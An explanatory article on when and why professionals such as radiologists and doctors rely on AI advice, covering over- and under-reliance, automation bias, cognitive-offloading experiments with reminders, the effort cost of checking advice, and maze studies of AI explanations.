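# When and why professionals rely on AI advice in high-stakes decisions

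## What it means to rely on AI advice

Relying on AI advice means letting the output of an AI system determine one's decision, wholly or in part. Doctors, judges, social workers, recruiters and lawyers receive this output as predictions, warnings or drafted text, and in most settings the decision remains theirs. Research on reliance grew out of studies of pilots and plant operators who worked alongside automated controls. The basic difficulty has not changed since then. People gain from following advice when it is right but lose when it is wrong, and they often cannot tell which it is without extra work.

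The difficulty is most serious in high-stakes decisions, where a mistake does grave harm, usually to someone other than the decision-maker, and a named person has to answer for it. If a judge overestimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, the defendant stays in jail under an order the judge signed.

Emergency radiology offers a simple case. A radiologist opens a CT scan of a patient's head to look for bleeding inside the skull. Software has already analysed the scan. If it detected a suspected bleed, a flag stands beside the patient's name in the worklist, and otherwise nothing does. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products of this kind over 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital, of which 176 showed a bleed. The best product flagged 159 of the bleeds, missed 17 and raised 39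 false flags. The on-call radiologists, most of them trainees, had missed 24 bleeds, and the software caught 17 of those. The radiologists in turn had found 10 of the 17 that the software missed. (Nobody re-examined the scans that both human readers and all three products had called clear, so any bleed that everyone overlooked is absent from these counts.)

A radiologist whose software flags possible abnormalities on brain scans can ignore its advice and read the scan alone. She can check the advice by studying the flagged region, or the whole brain if nothing is flagged, until she knows whether the software is right. She can accept the advice and sign a matching report without confirming that it is correct. Or the hospital can delegate the decision to the software, so that its output becomes the report and no person reviews it.

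In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) contrast relying on the AI with engaging with the task, which includes both working alone and checking the AI's advice. They add that real behaviour lies on a continuum. A radiologist who glances at a flagged spot for two seconds has done some checking, though perhaps not enough to catch an error. Proper checking takes time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which the median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds on scans with a false flag, and by 1 minute 5 seconds on scans where the software had missed a bleed.

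The US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2025), cleared one bleed detector on terms that rule out delegating the diagnosis to it. The software may flag scans but does not remove any from the queue, it is not a diagnostic device, and radiologists remain responsible for viewing the full images. A radiologist who trusts the software enough to sign off scans without opening them has still delegated the decision, even though the terms don't allow it.

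### Reliance, trust, agreement and compliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

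Professionals can also rely on advice they distrust. A doctor who thinks poorly of the bleed detector but has a long queue of scans might report the bleed it flagged and move on. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust", and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the possible motives for it.

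There is clinical evidence that people's reliance on a tool doesn't always match their trust in it. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues drew on their study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by other readers on other cases, and the harmful effects could occur even when readers said they mistrusted it. Trust still helps predict reliance, since the same paper cites experiments in which operators' ratings of trust strongly predicted how often they used a tool. But the link is only probabilistic, and *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that a researcher who measures only what people do may wrongly conclude that they trust the system.

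Agreement is easy to mistake for reliance. If a radiologist sees a flag and reports a bleed that she would have reported unaided, she did not rely on the advice, because it did not determine her decision. The Stockholm scans give an idea of how much agreement can arise in this way. The hospital was not using any of the three products at the time, so no radiologist saw a flag, yet the on-call readers and the best product both found the same 142 of the 176 bleeds. Counting matching answers as reliance would have wrongly included all 142.

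Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported the share of decisions that matched the AI's. That share does not show whether following the AI was a good idea. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may also scrutinise its reasoning less. Some of the Stockholm patients had more than one type of bleeding. If a radiologist finds one bleed on her own, feels confirmed because the software flagged it too, and stops looking, she has relied on the software for the rest of the search.

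Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is taking action because the alarm sounded. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, is taking no action because the system indicates that all is well. Alberdi and colleagues stress that the inaction must be "not merely coincidentally" in line with the system's silence. Both responses are reliance in the wider sense of letting advice determine a decision. A radiologist who skims a scan because the software didn't flag it has therefore relied on the software, but one who skims the same scan because the ward is calling has not.

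Relying on AI advice requires making the decision the advice suggests, and making it because of the advice. The second condition excludes some errors that a tool causes in other ways. For example, Alberdi and colleagues describe how a reader who is busy dismissing false prompts may fail to finish the search and miss a cancer. The tool contributes to this error, but the reader is not following its advice.

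### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Once the truth about a case is known, the professional's response falls into one of the table's four cells. Here, the absence of a flag counts as advice that the scan is clear.

| | The radiologist accepts the advice | The radiologist rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: she reports a real bleed that the software flagged, or clears a healthy scan that it left unflagged | Under-reliance: she dismisses the flag on a real bleed as an artefact, or reports a bleed on a healthy, unflagged scan |
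| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: she reports a bleed that is not there, or clears a scan on which the software missed one | Appropriate reliance: she dismisses a false flag, or finds a bleed that the software missed |

Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. In the Stockholm counts, the best product raised 198 flags, of which about one in five was false. It left 3,704 scans unflagged, and only 17 of those, or roughly one in 218, had a bleed. A radiologist who treated every unflagged scan as clear would almost always be right, which makes the habit easy to acquire, but each error would leave a patient's bleeding untreated.

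Järlevi and colleagues also calculated that an on-call reader and this product together could find 96.0 per cent of bleeds, against 86.4 per cent for the reader alone. They assumed that the reader accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false one. The 96.0 per cent figure therefore represents perfect reliance on the software's flags, and does not show how close real radiologists would come to it.

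These definitions depend on the outcome, not on whether the professional acted sensibly. Suppose a radiologist takes a reasonable look at a scan that the software didn't flag, and clears it, missing a bleed. She has over-relied if she would have found the bleed without the software's reassurance, even if most colleagues would also have cleared the scan. Other writers use "over-reliance" for a pattern of following the AI more often than would be best. Alberdi and colleagues object to the word because, like "complacency", it suggests that the user is at fault. They argue that it leads organisations to prescribe training when the problem may be the tool's design.

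The four-cell table also omits what the professional thought before seeing the advice. If a radiologist was going to miss the bleed anyway and the software missed it too, the table counts this as over-reliance, although the advice may have changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis instead set out all eight combinations of first judgement, advice and final decision, each either right or wrong.

One explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The term comes from research on pilots in simulated flight. Automation bias causes errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice without verifying it or despite evidence against it. People can also rely too little on automation. Lee and See give an example of each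 failure. A cruise ship's crew let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students who monitored gauges and a map in a simulated cockpit. Half had an automated aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce six events, of which the students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate. The students estimated that the aid's directives were about 82 per cent accurate when the true figure was 94, so excessive faith in the aid does not easily explain these errors.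 Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) separates automation bias from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that is nearly always right. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, a radiologist who skims unflagged scans because the system has gone months without a visible mistake fits both descriptions.

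### When the advice arrives and what form it takes

In an advice-first workflow, the professional sees the AI's output before forming a judgement. In a decide-first workflow, the professional records a judgement before seeing the output and may then revise it. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used a decide-first procedure, mainly because a recorded first judgement lets researchers see whether the advice changed the judgement. The newer formulas for reliance also depend on that first judgement. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people, so they are weak evidence about professionals.

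Hospitals use AI advice both before and after the radiologist reads a scan. A flag in the worklist is advice-first if the radiologist can see it. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* covers studies that used bleed detectors before the radiologist's reading and others that used them afterward as a second check. In one study, the software moved suspicious non-urgent scans up the queue without the radiologists' knowledge, and the median time to a report on those scans fell from 512 minutes to 19. Because the radiologists never saw the software's advice, they could not rely on it. The hospital had delegated only the order of reading to the software, and the radiologists still made the diagnoses.

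Rules that require professionals to decide before seeing advice can also lose their effect. In the mammography study, the procedure prohibited readers from reversing a decision to recall a patient after seeing the software's prompts. Alberdi and colleagues point out that readers can get around this without breaking the rule by waiting for the prompts before deciding whether to recall a patient with a borderline feature. Their first judgement is then no longer independent of the advice.

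The form of the advice affects how a professional can check it. An image detector marks a region or a whole scan, and the evidence for or against it is in the same image. A risk score, such as a patient's estimated probability of developing sepsis, concerns something that may not have happened yet, so a doctor has no evidence that would settle the question. She can also rely on a score partially, by moving her own estimate part of the way towards it. An alert interrupts only when a measurement or score crosses a threshold. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, insists that clinicians must not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a disease is absent.

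Language models answer in prose and may supply a diagnosis, a treatment plan and the reasons for both. AHRQ describes the clinician as a reviewer who accepts, rejects or revises what the system has drafted. Greengrass adds that fluency is not evidence of correctness, and that a generated explanation needs checking like any other output. A single answer can contain a correct diagnosis and a wrong dose, so a doctor may rely appropriately on one sentence and over-rely on the next. Doctors can also make omission errors without an alarm failing to sound, by taking the model's list of possible diagnoses as complete and never considering the one it left out.

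## Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to an external aid

A doctor who assumes that a language model's list of possible diagnoses is complete has handed part of her thinking to the model. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to change the information processing a task requires, so that the task takes less mental work. People offload when they tilt their heads to look at a rotated picture instead of rotating it mentally, follow a GPS device instead of recalling the route, or write a shopping list.

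AI advice fits this definition loosely. A doctor who types a patient's history into a language model has acted physically to save herself mental work, but a radiologist who finds a flag already in the worklist has done nothing to obtain it. Greengrass defines offloading in clinical work more widely, as transferring an operation such as recall, detection, synthesis or ranking to an external aid. By that definition, the radiologist offloads when she relies on the flag instead of doing her own search.

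Much of the experimental evidence on why people offload comes from studies of reminders. Reminders suit this research because an experimenter can calculate when using one helps each participant.

### Gilbert's circle task

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), describes an online task that the psychologist Sam Gilbert published in 2015. Participants drag ten numbered circles to the bottom edge of a box on the screen in numerical order. Before starting, they read an instruction to treat a circle differently, such as dragging number 3 to the top instead. They can keep this in mind while they move circles 1 and 2, or they can set a reminder by dragging circle 3 close to the top edge at the start and leaving it there, so that its position shows where it goes when its turn comes. People set the same kind of reminder when they put a parcel by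 the front door so they won't forget to take it.

Participants set more reminders when they had three instructions to remember than when they had one, and more when arithmetic questions interrupted them. Both conditions also made them less accurate when they had to rely on memory alone, so they offloaded most when memory was most likely to fail. Accuracy on the task weakly predicted whether people remembered to open a web link two, five and seven days later to collect a small payment, even though the task looks artificial. It predicted this better than the more traditional laboratory tests that Gilbert tried.

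This version measures how often people set reminders, but not whether they set too many. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal use of reminders*, therefore offered participants fewer points when they used reminders. Each trial now has 25 circles, ten of them special. A special circle appears in blue, for example, and fades to yellow after two seconds, and the participant must later drag it to the blue edge when its number comes up. Several of these instructions are pending at once, so people typically get 50 to 60 per cent right from memory, against 90 to 100 per cent with reminders. Before a trial, the participant chooses between earning 10 points for each correct special circle using memory and a smaller number, from 1 to 9, using reminders.

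Suppose someone gets 55 per cent right from memory and 100 per cent with reminders. Memory earns her 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 points per special circle on average. If the offer for using reminders is 5 points, she should rely on memory, but if it is 6 points she should take the reminders. Her break-even offer, which the researchers call the optimal indifference point, is 5.5, and the general formula is:

optimal indifference point = 10 × (accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders)

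The researchers measure both accuracies on trials where the participant must use one strategy or the other. From her free choices, they estimate her actual indifference point, the offer at which she is equally likely to choose either strategy. The reminder bias is the optimal point minus the actual one. If the person in the example switches to reminders at an offer of 4 points, her bias is 1.5. On a trial that offers 5 points, she will take the reminders and earn 50 points for the ten special circles, although she would have averaged 55 using memory.

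Studies with this task have consistently found a positive bias on average, meaning people choose reminders more often than would earn them the most points. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues also found that the size of a person's bias is stable over time. People with poorer memories set more reminders, but that does not explain the bias, because the formula for the best strategy already accounts for each person's accuracy.

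The reminders are correct, so the reminder bias differs from over-reliance on wrong advice. The formula for the bias also includes only points. Someone may think it worthwhile to give up half a point per circle to avoid the effort of remembering, but she would still be scored as biased.

### Underconfidence and effort avoidance

People might set too many reminders because they underestimate their memory, which is an error of metacognition (the judging and steering of one's own thinking). They might also do it to avoid the effort of remembering, even when they judge their memory correctly.

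In another study from 2015, Gilbert had participants do the circle task from memory and predict how well they would perform, then let them set reminders if they wished. Their actual accuracy and their beliefs about it independently predicted how many reminders they set. In one experiment, those beliefs were practically uncorrelated with actual accuracy (r = −0.01) but still predicted reminder-setting. In *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, Boldt and Gilbert (2019) found the same link when they left participants to think of using reminders themselves. Fewer people used them, but the less confident were still more likely to do so.

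In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) used a task closer to taking advice. Participants learned pairs of words and could save up to half the pairs on a computer. In the test, a correct answer won 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. On half the trials, participants could give up 3 points to see the first two letters of the answer, but only if they had saved that pair. A hint was therefore worth taking if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 7.5 percentage points. Over four experiments, participants' confidence in their memory predicted whether they used the saved information. In the model that best described their choices, people expect a hint to help more when their own memory is weaker.

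These correlations do not show whether confidence causes the behaviour. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues tested this by changing confidence directly. They gave some participants easy practice trials and others hard ones, and described the same level of performance to some as excellent and to others as leaving room for improvement. This shifted confidence without changing accuracy, and those who became more confident used fewer reminders. However, in a related experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues, described by Ngai and Gilbert (2026) in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, fake feedback about participants' working memory changed their confidence but not how much they offloaded in a pattern-copying task. Ngai and Gilbert suggest that participants may not have fully believed the feedback.

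However, underconfidence cannot fully explain the bias towards reminders. Participants who received both easy practice and praise became overconfident, so if false beliefs about memory were the only cause of the bias, they should have set too few reminders. They set fewer than the other participants but still more than was optimal.

Sachdeva and Gilbert (2020), in *Excessive use of reminders*, paid people for their performance to test whether effort avoidance explained their overuse of reminders. Payment gives people who are avoiding effort a reason to make it, but it shouldn't change the choices of people who misjudge their memory, because they are already choosing what they believe will score best. Payment reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, which suggests that effort avoidance contributes. This inference is uncertain because payment may also have made people work out the offers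 more carefully. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that remembering is unpleasant because it uses a limited capacity. Keeping one intention in mind leaves less room for others, while a phone can hold any number of alerts.

Setting a reminder also takes physical effort. In *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, Chiu and Gilbert (2023) had 52 participants close a pop-up window five times after each reminder they set on some trials, but required no extra clicks on others. The extra clicks reduced the share of special circles for which people set a reminder by 29 percentage points when there were two such circles, 50 points when there were four and 46 when there were six. With six circles, participants also made more errors when reminders required the extra clicks. With two circles, participants still set some reminders, although they remembered 96 per cent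 of the circles unaided and reminders did not measurably improve their accuracy.

More circles meant more clicks in this design, so Chiu and Gilbert ran a second experiment with 52 new participants and a fixed requirement of 15 clicks for the first reminder in a trial. People again set fewer reminders at every level of difficulty, and the reduction was greatest at the middle level. The researchers speculate that a little extra effort matters most when people are unsure which strategy to use. They found no significant correlation between confidence and reminder-setting in the first experiment, though they report some evidence of one across the paper as a whole.

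People may also overuse reminders because they are averse to risk. Reminders give a nearly certain result and memory an uncertain one, and people often prefer a certain gain to a gamble that is worth more on average. Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses*. Some participants gained points for the circles they remembered, as in earlier studies. Others lost 10 points for each circle they missed. For each correct circle, they lost nothing if they used memory and between 1 and 9 points if they used reminders. People tend to take more risks to avoid a loss, and the participants who faced losses did rely more on memory and came closer to the best strategy. In a second experiment, the more underconfident participants had a larger reminder bias under both framings, so framing adds to the effect of confidence rather than replacing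 it.

Habit also plays a part. Scarampi and Gilbert required participants to use either reminders or memory for a while, then let them choose. Participants tended to keep using the strategy they had been assigned.

### Training people to judge their own memory

If underconfidence causes some of the excess reminder use, teaching people how good their memory is should reduce it. Engeler and Gilbert (2020) tested this with 116 participants in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*. Half predicted their score before each of nine practice trials, then saw their actual score and whether they had over- or underestimated it. The other half did the same trials without predictions or feedback, and underestimated their unaided accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average. The trained group's average error was less than one percentage point, but they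 did not use fewer reminders. Their reminder bias was 1.64 points, against 1.16 in the untrained group.

Everyone in that experiment received the same payment regardless of score, so participants had little reason to try to remember, even once they knew they could. Ngai and Gilbert repeated the training with a £1 bonus for those who scored in the top half, and changed the task to measure the bias more sensitively. In their first experiment, with 164 participants, the untrained group expected to remember 47 per cent of the special circles and remembered 65 per cent. The group that had five practice trials with predictions and feedback expected to remember 59 per cent and remembered 70 per cent. The reminder bias was 1.60 points in the untrained group and 0.81 in the trained group.

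In a second experiment, with 416 participants, however, the average reminder bias did not fall. It was slightly higher after the full training (1.13 points) than without it (0.79). The average distance from the best strategy in either direction did shrink, from 2.42 points to 1.99. Ngai and Gilbert explain that training raised the confidence of people who had too little and lowered that of people who had too much, so the changes cancelled out in the average bias. This is plausible, but they had preregistered the average bias as their main outcome and had not preregistered the analysis of distance. The improvement was also small. Making predictions without learning the score did not significantly improve people's choices, and telling people explicitly that they had been over- or underconfident had no benefit beyond that of seeing the score.

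The bonus may explain why training affected behaviour in 2026 and not in 2020. But Ngai and Gilbert changed the payment and the task at the same time, so their experiments cannot separate their effects. If they are right about the bonus, people need both an accurate idea of their ability and a reason to use it.

### From remembering to judging

In these experiments, online volunteers dragged circles for points. Applying the results to professionals who receive AI advice requires several assumptions.

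Reminders are nearly always right. Engeler and Gilbert's participants scored 96 per cent with them, and the researchers excluded the four people, out of 133 tested, who did better from memory. With AI advice, the main worry is cases where people do better without the aid, as it was with the mammography software. Accepting advice too readily can lead someone to make errors she would otherwise have avoided, whereas setting too many reminders loses her a few points.

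The choice is also harder with advice than with reminders. In the circle task, people need to estimate only their own accuracy, because they can see almost at once that reminders work. A doctor has to estimate both her own accuracy and the AI's on the kind of case in front of her. If she diagnoses 80 per cent of such cases correctly but believes she gets only 70 per cent right, she will defer to software that gets 75 per cent right and do worse as a result. In one of the 2020 experiments, Gilbert, Bird and colleagues told participants which option was likely to earn them more points, and the reminder bias disappeared. To guide a radiologist in the same way, a hospital would have to know how accurate both she and the software are on scans like the one she is reading.

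Participants in most of these memory studies were underconfident, but professionals may be overconfident. Greengrass points out that overconfidence affects experienced as well as inexperienced clinicians. It should make people use aids too little, and Scarampi and Gilbert observed something like this in adults aged 65 to 84. Compared with younger adults, they overestimated their unaided memory and did not set enough reminders to make up for their poorer performance. Confidence could therefore influence offloading in doctors too, even if doctors were not biased towards using the aid. Effort avoidance would still push an overconfident doctor towards accepting advice that is laborious to check.

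AI advice differs from a reminder mainly in the mental work it replaces. A reminder stores an intention the person has already formed, whereas AI advice can replace the reasoning she would have used to reach a conclusion, and that reasoning is often what would have shown her the advice was wrong. Suppose a doctor asks a language model why a patient is short of breath, and it answers heart failure. If she had listed the possible causes herself, she might have thought of a blood clot in the lung and asked whether the patient had recently taken a long flight. If she starts from the model's answer, she may never ask, and will then know of nothing that conflicts with it. *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration* argues more generally that people who no longer select the information or build the framework themselves lack the material they would need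 to monitor their own thinking. Unlike a reminder, advice can also raise a possibility the person would never have considered.

People in the circle task decide whether to set a reminder, and even a few extra clicks deter them. In an advice-first workflow, the professional gets the advice automatically, but checking it takes effort. The training experiments depended on participants seeing their score after every trial, but a doctor who sends a patient home may wait weeks to learn whether she was right, or never find out.

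Confidence and effort probably also affect how professionals use advice, since both influence offloading in more than one task. Ngai and Gilbert cite a study in which confidence predicted people's use of reminders for their own everyday plans. But the reminder experiments cannot show how strong these influences are in a clinic, or whether they lead clinicians to accept too much advice or too little.

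### When people also stop judging the answer

In Risko and Gilbert's account, the person controls the offloading. She compares her own ability with what the aid offers, chooses between them, and uses the result to choose better next time. In *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that people who use generative AI may hand over this control as well. They call this metacognitive offloading, and define it as delegating metacognitive processes to an external tool, deliberately or not. A student might ask a language model to plan an essay, find the evidence and then assess the draft, and so never judge the work herself. Fluent results can also mislead her about her own competence, which makes her more likely to delegate again.

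Greengrass applies the term "metacognitive offloading" to clinicians who no longer judge for themselves whether the reasoning is adequate and whether the AI's output is accurate, well supported and applicable to the patient. This goes further than ordinary offloading. A doctor who has software summarise a long record has offloaded the reading, but she still judges whether the summary is good enough if she compares it with the latest blood results and considers what it might have left out. If she asks the software whether its summary is complete and accepts the reply, she has offloaded that judgement too. The idea overlaps with automation bias, but it refers specifically to the decision to stop weighing the evidence.

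Metacognitive offloading is so far mainly a proposal. Greengrass presents a framework and a hypothesis for others to test. Fan and colleagues build their model on existing studies of learning, but describe learners' paths through it as mainly hypothetical. They also accept that delegating a task completely can be sensible when the stakes are low and the result is easy to verify.

Some data are consistent with the idea. Greengrass cites an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Overall, their confidence tracked their accuracy less closely, and in about a third of cases it rose without justification. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes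 a possible mechanism, in which instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their thinking.

However, the clinicians with misplaced confidence may have examined the AI's answers carefully and found bad arguments convincing, rather than stopped judging. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to record what clinicians check before they accept an answer, as well as how confident they feel afterwards. Some people also continue to monitor and steer their own thinking while they use AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a field experiment in which access to a language model improved consultants' creative work, particularly among those who did this.

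## Effort as a cost in deciding whether to check advice

Doctors who keep judging an AI's answers for themselves work harder than those who simply accept them. One account of reliance holds that people check advice when they expect the benefit of checking to outweigh this extra effort, and otherwise accept it. The account draws on psychological experiments that did not involve advice.

### Why psychologists treat mental effort as a cost

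In 2010, Wouter Kool, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues introduced the demand selection task, which *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* explains in detail. A participant chooses between two patterns on a screen and then sees a coloured digit. She must judge either whether the digit is greater than five or whether it is odd, depending on its colour. After one pattern the colour often changes, so she has to keep switching rules, while after the other it rarely does. The researchers don't tell her about this difference, and they invite her to choose whichever pattern she prefers.

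Most people come to favour the easier pattern. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 participants chose it 65 per cent of the time. They were right on 95 per cent of the easier judgements and 93 per cent of the harder ones, so a wish to avoid errors probably explains little of the preference. Participants with higher IQs avoided the harder pattern slightly more, which suggests that the preference isn't confined to people who struggle with the task. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, which used a different pair of tasks, 50 participants chose the easier task on 87 per cent of trials.

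Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured the cost of mental effort in money. In their method, effort discounting, people choose between a fixed sum for a harder task and a smaller sum for an easier one. The experimenters adjust the smaller sum after each choice until the participant finds the two offers equally attractive. If she is indifferent between $2 for the harder task and $1.50 for the easier one, the extra effort costs her 50 cents. Westbrook and colleagues found that this cost varied with the difficulty of the task, the person's age and their general inclination to think hard.

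Effort also puts people off more when it is due sooner. Johnson and Most (2022), in *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later*, asked people to imagine working for a $20 reward immediately, in a day or in a month. The sooner the work was due, the less they valued the reward. A hospital committee may therefore find it easy to agree that doctors should check every recommendation, because its members don't have to do the checking right away.

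Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen's theory of the expected value of control proposes how the brain might use such costs. For each amount of mental effort it could apply, the brain estimates the value of the likely outcomes and subtracts a cost that grows with the effort. It then applies the amount with the highest result. According to the theory, people work harder when the reward is larger or effort makes more difference to the outcome, and less hard when the cost of effort is higher.

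But people don't always avoid effort. In one experiment in *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making*, only about 20 per cent of participants chose tasks by how demanding they were, while others seemed to prefer a particular kind of task. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* found that people were largely indifferent between two similar levels of difficulty. A radiologist may enjoy reading scans, or barely notice the extra work of a second look.

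Kool's participants also gained nothing by choosing the harder pattern, as *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* points out. Checking advice, by contrast, can prevent an error. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* found that people strongly preferred the easier of two tasks overall, but some chose the harder one, especially when it might earn them more.

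### When checking pays

A simplified model illustrates what this account implies about advice. It does not come from any of the studies described here.

Suppose the advice is right with probability p. A professional who checks it ends up right with probability q, and checking costs her c. Being right is worth V, in the same units as c, and being wrong is worth nothing. On average, accepting the advice gives her pV and checking it gives her qV − c. She should therefore check if:

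(q − p)V > c

Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time (p = 0.90), a professional who checks its advice is right 96 per cent of the time (q = 0.96), and a right decision is worth 100 more than a wrong one (V = 100). Checking then gains her 6 on average, so it is worthwhile if the effort it takes, c, is 4 on the same scale, but not if it is 8. If a better AI is right 95 per cent of the time and checking still leaves her right 96 per cent of the time, the gain falls to 1, and she should stop checking even if c is only 4.

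The better AI has made her decisions slightly worse. She was right 96 per cent of the time when she checked the weaker AI's suggestions, and she is right 95 per cent of the time now that she accepts the better AI's without checking. She is still better off by her own reckoning, because she counts the effort of checking as a loss of 4 points, which left her with 92 before. But a patient, who bears none of that effort, would prefer that she went back to checking the weaker AI.

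The table adds a case in which being right is worth ten times as much.

| Value of being right (V) | Chance the advice is right (p) | Gain from checking | Check if c = 4? | Check if c = 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 6 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 0.95 | 1 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 10 | Yes | Yes |

When V is 1,000, she should check in every case. This implies that professionals with much at stake should nearly always check, since a missed bleed inside the skull matters far more than a minute of a radiologist's effort. It is therefore puzzling that professionals sometimes accept wrong advice they could have caught.

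Part of the answer may be that V in the model is the value to the person who checks. If an error kills a patient, the doctor may suffer distress and face a complaint and perhaps legal blame. A doctor who cares about her patients will also count much of their loss as her own, while a recruiter who never hears again from the people she rejects may count very little of theirs.

Checking also takes time that the professional could spend on something else. In the Stockholm study of head scans, about one in 218 scans that the best software didn't flag had a bleed. If a radiologist took one minute to check each of these scans and found every bleed, she would still spend more than three and a half hours for each one she found. That may well be worth it, but other patients would wait longer for their results.

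If those patients have as much at stake, c rises along with V. Suppose V is 1,000 and checking one case takes time that would be worth 80 to the next patient. Checking gains only 60, so it isn't worthwhile, as was also true when V was 100 and c was 8. High stakes favour checking only if they are high relative to the value of whatever else the professional could do with her time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they had no time to study explanations of individual predictions. They asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated, which would let them estimate p roughly without investigating it patient by patient.

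The model also assumes that checking makes the professional more accurate. If q is lower than p, checking makes her decisions worse, however little effort it takes.

### Changing the cost of checking in a maze

To test whether people respond to the effort and benefits of checking advice, Vasconcelos and colleagues had them solve mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct, and the AI suggested one. It was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

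The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Someone who picked exits at random would accept a quarter of the wrong suggestions. Across five online studies, 731 people took part and received a basic payment of $4 for 20 minutes.

Study 1 varied maze difficulty. Its 340 participants worked on either easy and medium mazes (10 and 25 squares across) or hard ones (50 squares across). Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, where it saved the most work. It made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on medium ones. They had also predicted that the path's effect on hard mazes would depend on how much a participant likes demanding thought, but found no clear evidence of this.

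Study 2 made the explanation harder to use. Another 170 people saw the AI's route as a written list of moves, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than the people in Study 1 who saw the highlighted path. In an exploratory analysis, the written list was no better than no explanation.

Study 3 made errors in the hard mazes more obvious. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped at the wall it should not have crossed. For 15 others, it continued beyond the wall in blue, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. The groups were small, and the researchers had not registered predictions for this study.

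In Study 4, 114 participants solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher.

The table gives the estimated differences in over-reliance. A positive number means more over-reliance in the first condition than in the second.

| Study | First condition | Second condition | Difference (95% credible interval) |
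|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium maze, no explanation | Easy maze, no explanation | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| 1 | Easy maze, no explanation | Easy maze, highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | Medium maze, no explanation | Medium maze, highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1 | Hard maze, no explanation | Hard maze, highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | Medium maze, written list | Medium maze, highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
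| 2 | Hard maze, written list | Hard maze, highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 3 | Hard maze, no explanation | Hard maze, path stops at wall | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
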